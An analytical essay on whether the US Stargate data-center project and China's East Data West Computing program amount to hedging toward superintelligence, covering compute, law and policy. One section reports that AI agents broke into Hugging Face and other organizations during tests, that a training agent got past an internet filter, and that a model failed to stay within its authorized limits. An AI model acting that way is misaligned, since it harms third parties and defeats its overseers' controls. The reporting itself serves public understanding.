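In practice, Stargate is more a name for many contracts than a single company. At the flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle operates them, and OpenAI uses the computing. In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips. LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter*, a skeptical French account, describes Stargate as a call for financing to help OpenAI end its dependence on Microsoft's data centers. It adds that Oracle's cloud business had planned to occupy the first two Abilene buildings anyway.

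### How much of it is running?

OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had already reached its 2029 goal of 10 gigawatts of US computing capacity. One gigawatt can power about 750,000 American homes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. But OpenAI had contracted three of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including two from Amazon, and 90 days is too short to build a two-gigawatt data center. According to LeMagIT, the servers running OpenAI's services across all hosts totaled 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Most of the 10 gigawatts was therefore almost certainly under contract but not yet in operation.

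The individual sites are at very different stages:

| Site | Latest known status | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Two of eight buildings running in March 2026; the other six due by mid-2026 | About 1.2 GW when complete |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Under construction; state permit for a gas plant in November 2026 | 2.6 GW of on-site power |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Under construction | 5.1 million H100-equivalents projected for late 2028 |
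| Wisconsin | Construction reportedly under way by early 2026 | – |
| Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas | Announced in late 2025 | – |
| SB Energy campus | Leased by OpenAI in August 2026 | 10 GW |

The Abilene figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. If the last six buildings opened on schedule, the Abilene campus now supplies about an eighth of OpenAI's 10-gigawatt goal. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* lists the campuses announced in late 2025. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the largest single deal, for a campus as big as OpenAI's original goal.

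The Shackelford County campus, called Stargate Frontier, shows how much has to happen between an announcement and a working data center. Vantage Data Centers is building it for OpenAI. The power supplier, VoltaGrid, first obtained a permit for 210 gas engines, enough for less than half of the site's needs. On November 19, 2026, Texas approved 620 engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). Construction was well along by October, but the approval doesn't mean that the engines are running.

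Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* measures the New Mexico site in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. If its projection is right, and if engineers could use the whole site for one training run, the run in the earlier example that took 72 days on 200,000 chips would take less than three days. No government has ever had that much AI computing available to it, and the United States government wouldn't own this site.

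Money is harder to trace than construction. Oracle reportedly carried more than $100 billion in debt to pay for its Stargate commitments by March 2026, and its free cash flow had turned negative. That month Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have taken Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts toward 2. Financing talks had failed, winter weather had knocked out some of the cooling, and the extra power was about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling a new generation of chips with far lower running costs. OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere, and its larger 4.5-gigawatt agreement with Oracle went ahead. (LeMagIT reported that the companies were abandoning Abilene altogether. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect," and Tom's Hardware found the existing campus unaffected.)

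This looks like a customer comparing prices. A government that was hedging might also prefer newer chips, but it would have less reason to give up a site because each answer cost too much.

### What Washington contributes

The federal government contributes mainly by making data centers easier to permit. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an order Trump signed in July, directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers needing more than 100 megawatts and to make suitable federal land available. It also provides for loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects. The order covers data centers for inference as well as training, so it doesn't favor the kind of site a dash would need.

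The government is one of many customers, and its direct purchases are tiny compared with Stargate's promised $500 billion. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, or 0.04 percent of that amount.

The president also cannot guarantee that building continues. Texas, which had stopped approving gas plant permits for two months, issued the one for the Shackelford County plant. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing all data center permits until the state has new guardrails. New York has imposed a one-year moratorium, 16 more states are considering bans, and at least 100 municipalities have passed their own, according to LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок для компаній* (2026), a Ukrainian report drawing on the Financial Times. Republicans lost several important races in the November 2026 midterms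 to Democrats who opposed new data centers.

Congress may help with part of this. A bipartisan Senate bill would set a two-year deadline for full environmental impact statements and give opponents 150 days to sue. It would also make data centers pay for the transmission lines they need, as The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) explains. Lawmakers have to find time for it alongside budget bills and other December 11 deadlines.

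Later in November Trump went further and said he wanted to stop American companies from building data centers abroad, or to impose a "tremendous tax" on them if they did, according to *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* (Morales, 2026). This policy would suit a hedging state, because US law reaches chips in Texas but may not reach chips in the Gulf. But it would also appeal to a president who wanted construction jobs, and Trump's stated worry was that China would take the overseas sites. *Trump megtiltja az amerikai cégeknek, hogy külföldön építsenek adatközpontokat* (444, 2026), citing BBC coverage, reports that he offered few details and said most of his cabinet was hearing the idea for the first time, which suggests that it may not have been part of a long-term plan for national computing.

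### What the government could claim in an emergency

Until the Defense Production Act lost its requisition power in 1953, the president could take private property whenever he considered its use necessary for national defense, as Schadlow explains in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*.

The Defense Production Act still gives the federal government considerable power. The Pentagon routinely uses it to put federal orders first, and includes a clause invoking the Act in nearly all its eligible contracts. The same part of the Act also allows the president to "allocate materials, services, and facilities," though no president has used this power since the Cold War, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. Data centers plausibly count as facilities and cloud computing as a service, so a president might be able to order Oracle to set aside part of a campus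 for a government project while Oracle continued to own and operate it. Nobody knows whether the courts would allow an order for the whole campus.

In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress hadn't authorized it. The Military Selective Service Act still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote it for factories that make goods for the armed forces, and it would apply awkwardly to an AI training run.

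A less dramatic provision of the Defense Production Act might be more useful in a rapid push toward superintelligence. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements, under which competing companies can coordinate for national defense with some protection from antitrust law. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the few sections of the Act that never expire. A president could use it to ask OpenAI, Google and other companies to pool their chips, and they could legally agree, though they would be free to refuse.

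For a dash, the government would need not only chips but also the companies' best models and the engineers who know how to improve them. A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard these are to command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the Act allowed this depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that ambiguities in the law helped both sides. An order to train a new model, which a dash would require, would presumably be harder to defend than an order for a service the company already sells.

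On February 27, Hegseth responded to Anthropic's refusal by designating the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, dismissed the designation as political theater. Whatever the designation's legal merits, trying to do without one of the country's leading AI developers was odd if officials thought of such companies as a national reserve.

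Informal pressure may work better than the law. In November 2026 senior Pentagon officials reportedly discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure Nvidia into bringing back its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The law offers no clear way to appoint a chief executive, but an official said the government could threaten to make Nvidia shift production to military projects. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* cites the Washington Post for this account and includes a Pentagon official's denial that the conversations happened. Huang returned, and Trump said he had personally persuaded the board. If a president can do that, he can probably also get a great deal of computing by asking for it.

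Congress is considering whether to renew the Act with tighter limits, but none of the debate concerns a computing reserve for superintelligence. If the government has a plan to take over commercial clusters, it hasn't asked Congress for the powers to carry it out reliably.

### Three accounts of the purpose

OpenAI has said openly that it is pursuing superintelligence. Two weeks before the Stargate announcement, Altman wrote on his blog that the company was turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word." In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he described OpenAI as, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company." The Stargate announcement first promises jobs, reindustrialization and "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies," then describes the project as a critical step toward artificial general intelligence.

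These statements are the opposite of what a hedger would say. Iran's officials, for example, insisted for years that their nuclear program was for electricity. Companies exaggerate to impress investors, so the statements may overstate how close OpenAI is to superintelligence or how single-mindedly focused it is on that goal, but they are consistent with its plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

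The White House talks mainly about leadership. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan contains nearly a hundred federal actions (White House, *Fact Sheet* on the Genesis Mission, 2025) and has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy (White House, *Fact Sheet* on AI in national security, 2026). Building infrastructure at home is consistent with hedging, with pursuing superintelligence and with ordinary industrial policy. Officials also want the government and American allies to use American AI as widely as possible, which suggests that they see it at least as much as a product to sell as a hedge.

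The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a federal compute program. In November 2025 Trump told the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-driven research, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The work he assigned was scientific discovery in fields such as energy and materials, and much weaker AI might be useful for that too, not only superintelligence. The platform would give the state its own researchers and machines, so it deserves more attention as a possible hedge than its size alone would justify, though it doesn't show that the government is holding anything back.

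In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, in which he promised to enhance "our global AI dominance" and made it national policy to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). The order is mostly about protecting computer systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under it, the government seeks a month's access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. Early access would be useful to a government that might one day want to take over a frontier project, but one that already planned to would probably have kept the 90 days.

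On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence," in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). He said "artificial" was the wrong word for something so powerful, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, which arguably includes spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a better definition.

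This matters for anyone looking for evidence of intent, because a foreign analyst who searched American documents for "super intelligence" would find almost no uses of the term before September 2026 and many afterward, even though the government's actions had not changed. Officials mainly wanted to improve the technology's image at a time when 73 percent of respondents in one poll said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

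Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors under the September 29 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* also describes the accord as a voluntary agreement that would leave the companies to police themselves. None of its reported terms limit the size of training runs or reserve computing for the state.

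Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints in full, he said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes the group's task as coordination, with a report due within 120 days, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* makes clear that it won't be a research laboratory. Its other leaders are the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It will also consult consumer groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). From abroad, it could still look like the headquarters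 of a secret program, because an intelligence chief is in charge and the Pentagon is represented. Clayton also gave a reason to race when he said, "The risk of not being first is high."

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, has made the most direct proposal. In its November 2024 annual report, it recommended that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. It defined the term as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for the goods they needed.

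A program like that would have given the government a superintelligence strategy, with the money and legal priority to carry it out. The word "racing" in the recommendation makes clear that the program would have pursued superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were warning about this kind of project when they wrote that an open bid for dominance would provoke sabotage. Congress doesn't appear to have adopted the recommendation. The Legal 500's list of disputes in this year's unfinished defense bill includes AI and chip supply chains, but no national project to build superintelligence.

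OpenAI wants to build superintelligence, the White House wants America to lead, and the commission wanted the government to join the race. Their statements differ in how far they go, but none describes an option to hold in reserve.

### More chips, less training

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI traced the attack to its own systems on July 20 and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On August 18, it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The paused training, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, was preparing OpenAI's latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement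 learning run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Anthropic's models breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported in July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company says it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to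 other incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Construction continued throughout. Deutscher reported the 10-gigawatt lease on August 17, the day before OpenAI announced its first pause, and crews were working in Shackelford County in October. For a few weeks, the United States looked as an outsider would expect it to look if it were hedging toward superintelligence. Its capacity was growing rapidly, and its leading developers could have trained more but chose not to.

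These decisions still weren't restraint in the hedger's sense. Companies made them, and nothing in these accounts suggests that a federal official ordered them. A hedging state stops short of a weapon because the weapon would bring sanctions, attack or a rival's response, and it starts again if its security gets worse. OpenAI stopped because it had lost control of some of its agents, and it meant to continue once it had better safeguards, whatever China was doing. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is even weaker evidence of hedging, since the company already had the model and only held back from selling it.

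Anthropic's restraint resembles a hedger's in that it depends partly on how rivals are doing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it wouldn't pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. But its rivals are mostly other American companies, and it wants to avoid falling behind in building the technology.

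The pauses weaken one objection to hedging, that companies under commercial pressure could never stop. The companies stopped for weeks, at some cost, so a government that wanted to impose restraint would know it was physically and commercially possible. However, other countries might not notice the restraint, because satellites can photograph 620 gas engines in Texas but not a canceled training run.

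### Stargate against the five conditions

**State strategy** is only partly present. Trump and his officials have chosen to promote American AI and have changed permitting rules to help. But the government adopted Stargate after the companies had designed it, much as Japan's Foreign Ministry wrote of keeping a nuclear option years after Japan had chosen its route to plutonium. Neither the rules nor the speeches show officials shaping the program to prepare for a future dash to superintelligence. Officials could have required connected sites or shared control, but there's no sign that they did.

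The American case is much stronger on **domestic capacity**. No other country has comparable computing on its own soil, or companies so close to the frontier. Dependence on Taiwan's factories would hurt the United States over several years, because it would need new chips to replace old ones and expand its supply. That dependence would matter far less in a push toward superintelligence lasting a few months, since a blockade of Taiwan wouldn't switch off the chips already in Abilene. It is less clear whether the state controls those chips. It can claim priority and apply pressure, but it would need the owners' cooperation for almost everything else.

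The **speed** condition is uncertain for the same reasons as any dash to superintelligence. If OpenAI gets its automated researcher by 2028 and the technology works as the company hopes, the United States could plausibly meet the condition. It is probably closer to doing so than any other country, but it still doesn't have a demonstrated option in Levite's sense.

The case fails on **restraint**. The United States has not limited training runs, barred the use of AI in AI research, or stated a point at which companies should stop. Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese firms. A government that urges its companies to reach superintelligence before China is not deliberately stopping short of it.

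Without restraint, the **purpose** condition has little left to explain. Officials may well value the option of a government-run project, but the public evidence shows them valuing jobs, exports, military advantage and being first, all of which require using the technology rather than keeping it in reserve.

### An option without a program?

A supporter of the hedging interpretation could accept most of this and still argue that the United States is hedging, because the state doesn't need to own Stargate or write a plan for it. It can let investors pay for the chips, keep them on American soil, cultivate the companies' leaders, arrange early access to new models, and rely on emergency law and presidential pressure if a rival pulls ahead. Taxpayers would lose little if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, and the president could call the companies' leaders if it turned out to be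 close. Levite and Dalton don't require a formal strategy, so the lack of a document doesn't rule out hedging.

The best case for calling the American approach a hedge is that private investment has given Washington a latent capability it didn't have to pay for. The Anthropic dispute shows how unreliable that capability is, but a real emergency would change how companies, courts and voters behave.

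A government that hedges on nuclear weapons stops its scientists short of building a bomb but can later tell them to proceed. Stargate doesn't fit this pattern because OpenAI's researchers are already pursuing superintelligence, with the president's encouragement. If a civilian company in Iran had announced that it was building a bomb as fast as it could, and the supreme leader had praised it for creating jobs, nobody would have called that hedging just because the government hadn't nationalized the company.

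Washington may be hedging in a narrower sense. It has not started a national superintelligence project of the kind the congressional commission proposed, but it has kept most of what it would need to start one. This preserves the government's option to take control of the work later, though for now the companies are deciding whether the work happens at all. A planner in Beijing may not think it matters much whether the US government is racing to build superintelligence itself or encouraging its companies to do so.

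Clayton's report, due around the beginning of February 2027, could change this assessment. If it proposed both a limit on what companies may train and a standing arrangement for the government to use their clusters in a crisis, the United States would look much more like a hedger. A call for faster building and fewer rules would be further evidence of pursuit.

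## China's East Data West Computing program

Unlike Stargate, which companies started and a president later supported, East Data West Computing began in the Chinese bureaucracy. It was meant to solve a problem with the location of China's data centers. Most were in the east, near their customers, where land and electricity were scarce. The west had plenty of both, and on some days it had more wind and solar power than it could use.

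In May 2021 four agencies issued a plan for computing hubs across the country. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, lists them as the Communist Party's internet commission, the industry ministry, the energy administration and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planner. In February 2022 the NDRC and three other central departments approved eight hubs and plans for ten clusters of data centers. Three hubs surround the big eastern cities. *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West* (Jin, 2022) lists the other five, all in the west, as Chengdu-Chongqing, Gansu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. In an interview published by China's State Council, NDRC official Sun Wei compared the project to the one that carries water from China's south to its north.

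Four of the northern and western hubs would take work that could wait, such as offline analysis and backups, while the others served businesses that needed fast answers (China Daily, 2022). Training an AI model can also wait, and some of it now happens in the west. But there is little sign that the planners had AI training in mind in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT's release. Liu Jiamin (2021), a researcher in the Mizuho banking group, listed the plan's nine main tasks, which ranged from energy-saving standards to data security, and none was about training large AI models. An NDRC director did mention AI that month, along with big data and blockchain, among the technologies the hubs would help develop (China's State Council, 2021).

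A second plan followed in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. According to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023), five agencies wanted the hubs to supply more than 60 percent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, and core technologies to be "basically safe and reliable" by then. In Chinese policy, "safe and reliable" usually means hard for foreigners to cut off. The agencies also wanted to join the scattered centers into one national network. "Using computing power should be as convenient as using electricity," the engineer Gao Wen says in Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). A later government plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (Action Plan for Interconnecting Computing Power), sets a goal of linking most public computing in the country by 2028.

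How much computing has moved west is disputed. In the ChinaTalk newsletter article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, Irene and Nick rank provinces by their share of China's chips in 2025. Hebei, next to Beijing, came first, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia came fourth and fifth. They also think the planners misjudged the economics. The NDRC had argued that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but the chips and buildings for a large AI site cost far more than operating it. On one estimate they cite, electricity is about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt site.

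New data centers may be distributed differently. BloombergNEF, an energy research group, finds that more than half of China's data center projects are now in the north and northwest, and expects those regions to have about a third of the country's working capacity by 2030, according to Inc. Russia. These figures can be consistent with the earlier account of chips already installed, because they mostly describe data centers that haven't been built yet.

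### How much computing does China have?

China's official total for AI computing was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. *2026世界计算大会发布中国算力发展十大趋势* (Wang, 2026), a report from a computing conference in Changsha, puts the total at 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year.

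At 10^15 operations per second each, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, 2,592 EFLOPS would be about 2.6 million chips. That is about half the five million or more AI processors that Pruet and colleagues very roughly estimate for the United States, but there are several reasons not to trust the comparison.

The first is numerical precision, because chips do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter, often about twice as many with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Cui (2026) reported in *我国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* that the industry ministry's chief engineer gave the June total, 2,185 EFLOPS, in 16-bit operations. Many other announcements leave out the precision, so a reader can't tell whether two totals measure the same thing.

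Statisticians also disagree about what to include. For 2022, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gave a total of 180 EFLOPS when it counted data centers and 302 when it counted equipment, in its white paper on computing power, *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023). The lower figure combined ordinary servers, AI chips and supercomputers, according to a note in the academy's *中国综合算力评价白皮书* (2023). Officials now publish a separate AI total, but private analysts still reach different numbers. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast that the AI total would reach 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The official count had passed that figure by the end of September 2026.

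Even an accurate total would only add up the chips' peak speeds. An old chip with little memory and poor software is counted at its full peak speed, although it may reach a much smaller share of that peak on a training run than a new chip does.

Measuring power avoids some of these problems. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centers building by building for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, against 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. Earlier estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. Power is probably the better rough comparison, though it includes data centers that do no AI work, and inefficient chips use more power for the same result.

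Investment figures are even less complete. Guizhou, one of the flagship western hubs, spent more than 22 billion yuan (about $3.1 billion) on computing facilities in 2025 and nearly tripled its capacity to 150 EFLOPS, China Daily (2026) reported. That is about half of 1 percent of what Carnegie expects America's biggest technology companies to spend on clusters this year. According to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*, Beijing is also considering a program called "Six Networks," worth several trillion yuan, but it covers water, power grids, underground pipes and logistics as well as computing. Outsiders can't tell how much of that money would go to AI chips.

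### Could the network train one model?

The earlier example of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run shows how important it is to connect the sites. The table assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and reaches 40 percent of that in practice.

| Chinese computing used | EFLOPS | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One center with 10,000 chips | 10 | About 4 years |
| One cluster with 100,000 chips | 100 | 145 days |
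| Computing that a national platform could schedule, end of 2025 | 110 | 132 days |
| Computing gathered on the industry ministry's platform, September 2026 | 362 | 40 days |
| All AI computing, September 2026 | 2,592 | Under 6 days |

China has 52 AI centers with more than 10,000 chips each, according to the Bulgarian report *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (24 chasa, 2026). Its largest single clusters are now passing 100,000 chips, and one of those could complete the run alone in under five months if its chips were as fast as the table assumes. The table's bottom three rows require many scattered sites to work as one machine, which no Chinese operator appears to have demonstrated at close to this scale.

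The chips themselves are a serious obstacle. Officials don't publish what share comes from Nvidia, Huawei or smaller Chinese makers, and US export controls have kept out the best foreign ones. In a forecast that Wang reports, a government research institute expects several incompatible designs to coexist for a long time and considers making them work together a central task. Until engineers do that, the largest pool available for one run is probably the largest group of similar chips, which is much less than 2,592 EFLOPS.

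Connections between the hubs are better. China has built more than 70 high-capacity routes between them and other key areas. The one-way delay between hubs had fallen below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2022, but for training, capacity matters more than delay. Hubei province has 400-gigabit routes between its main cities, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. At that speed, the 1-terabyte update in the earlier example would take 20 seconds instead of 80.

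Wu Hequan, a senior engineer at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said publicly in September that data centers around Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei could divide a single task, partly by giving each site different data. He presented this as a way to get more out of the region's computers. Those sites are close together, and doing the same between Inner Mongolia and Guizhou would be much harder.

### Who decides what the chips do?

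The state can monitor far more of the country's computing than it can direct. By mid-2026 the national network's monitoring and distribution platform was connected to about 70 percent of the country's AI computing, but at the end of 2025 it could schedule only 110 EFLOPS, or 7 percent of the total. The industry ministry's separate platform had gathered 14 percent by September. The interconnection plan describes its approach as "market-led, government-promoted," and the platforms mostly help customers find computing to rent.

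That could change fairly quickly. Chongqing alone aims to have 100 EFLOPS of schedulable AI computing by 2027, according to its government's June 2026 plan for the local hub. The state also owns the big telecom companies that run much of the network, and the party chooses their bosses, so an order to clear their machines for a national project would meet less resistance than an American president could expect from Oracle. China's mobilization latency, as Pruet and colleagues call it, might therefore be short for those machines.

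The companies that make China's best models don't depend on the public platforms, though. DeepSeek and Z.AI are building data centers of at least a gigawatt in the north. In August, Envision, a private green technology company, opened a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which it plans to expand to 2 gigawatts. Everlyn and colleagues find that the country's largest tenant leases a fifth of all capacity, which would be nearly 5 gigawatts.

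These companies benefit from the state's program, because Ulanqab has cheap power and the planners want data centers there. But no one would choose to train a frontier model on a platform that matches small firms with spare machines. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which one center with 10,000 chips could do in about 12 days. A developer that needs more than that would rather control one large cluster than use a share of 50 centers run by others. If Beijing ever decided to race to superintelligence, it would probably turn to the companies first.

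### A reserve, or too many buildings?

Across China, 71.4 percent of the rack space in computing facilities had equipment in it at the end of June, an industry ministry official said in Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). This figure doesn't measure idle computing, because empty racks have no chips and the chips in full racks may sit mostly idle. Empty racks with power and cooling would be a useful emergency reserve for a government with a large stock of chips to install, but good chips are what China finds hardest to get.

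Some capacity does seem to be idle as well. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," a Shanghai network executive said at an industry meeting in November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The spare machines have the wrong kind of chip for customers, are in the wrong province, or are free at the wrong time of day. Everlyn and colleagues, who have the best outside data, think the popular story that China's data centers are empty is lazy. Their count and the executive's complaint are compatible, since a market can be busy overall and still have many badly chosen chips.

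This idle capacity doesn't look like a planned reserve, which should have modern, similar chips and funding to keep them that way. Beijing is also trying to put it to use, which it wouldn't do if it wanted spare chips on hand. Data centers in the hubs must meet minimum rates of use, and large projects now need central approval before construction starts, to stop speculators and rival local governments from building the same thing twice. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers that subsidize computing, according to Lian (2026).

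Poor planning and the usual delay between opening a data center and filling it better explain the empty racks. Provinces compete for data centers because hub status brings investment, and some can't easily afford mistakes. (The web page for TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* describes Guizhou as "drowning in debt.") The share of racks in use is therefore not evidence either way about whether the program is a hedge.

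### What Beijing says it wants

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for deepening East Data West Computing and building the national network. The network is supposed to support "AI Plus," the government's program for using AI in factories, hospitals, public services and research. Officials often measure progress in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, said that daily use had passed 500 trillion tokens by the end of June.

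In South China Morning Post's *China is spending billions on a national computing network*, Liu also explained why the country needs one network. He called computing power "the core productive force for a country" and said it was needed in fields including new materials, drugs, gene technology and space exploration, but he did not list superintelligence. He hoped it would bring breakthroughs in technologies such as quantum information.

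President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. He said that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI development, so that it improves the welfare of all humanity (Xinhua, 2026). The speech was for foreign guests and should be given only the limited weight such speeches usually get.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, said China should attach importance to developing general AI and to preventing its risks. Some executives go much further, such as Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal and that general AI would be only a beginning. China therefore has some of the same split as the United States, between companies that talk about superintelligence and officials who talk about the economy.

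When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, but they gave the talks different names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which otherwise nearly match and both include a channel for reporting AI incidents.

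Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, "Super Intelligence." Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. Its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence." Trump's order later gave "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, so the disagreement was about a name. The American text is not evidence that China has made a promise about superintelligence or admitted to building it.

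Neither text limits training runs or chips. According to CBS News, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and complained that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." At the same summit, both governments said that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but they had no similar commitment to each other on superintelligence.

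The White House said the next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As of November 23, neither government appears to have published an account of one.

### Is China racing?

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris write that China's announced infrastructure investments of about a quarter of a trillion dollars "could be viewed as a first decisive move" toward a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy. They give the figure at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for China's lower prices. This adjustment is reasonable for concrete and wages, but it overstates what the money can buy in imported chips.

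Their better argument is about theft. National security professionals told them that China might watch an American lab get close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, sabotage the lab, and have its own leading companies finish the work. That plan would require a lot of working chips at the right moment, but not a lead in research. East Data West Computing is helping to provide the power and buildings for those chips.

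Other outside analysts see strategic aims. ICDS's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), a study from an Estonian defense institute, lists a smaller gap with the United States in computing power and better AI for the Chinese military among the program's likely effects. Liu Wenqiang, the deputy head of the institute whose forecast Wang reports, calls computing power a key field for seizing the "commanding heights" of future development. But a country can want better military AI and a stronger economy without wanting superintelligence, or even believing in it.

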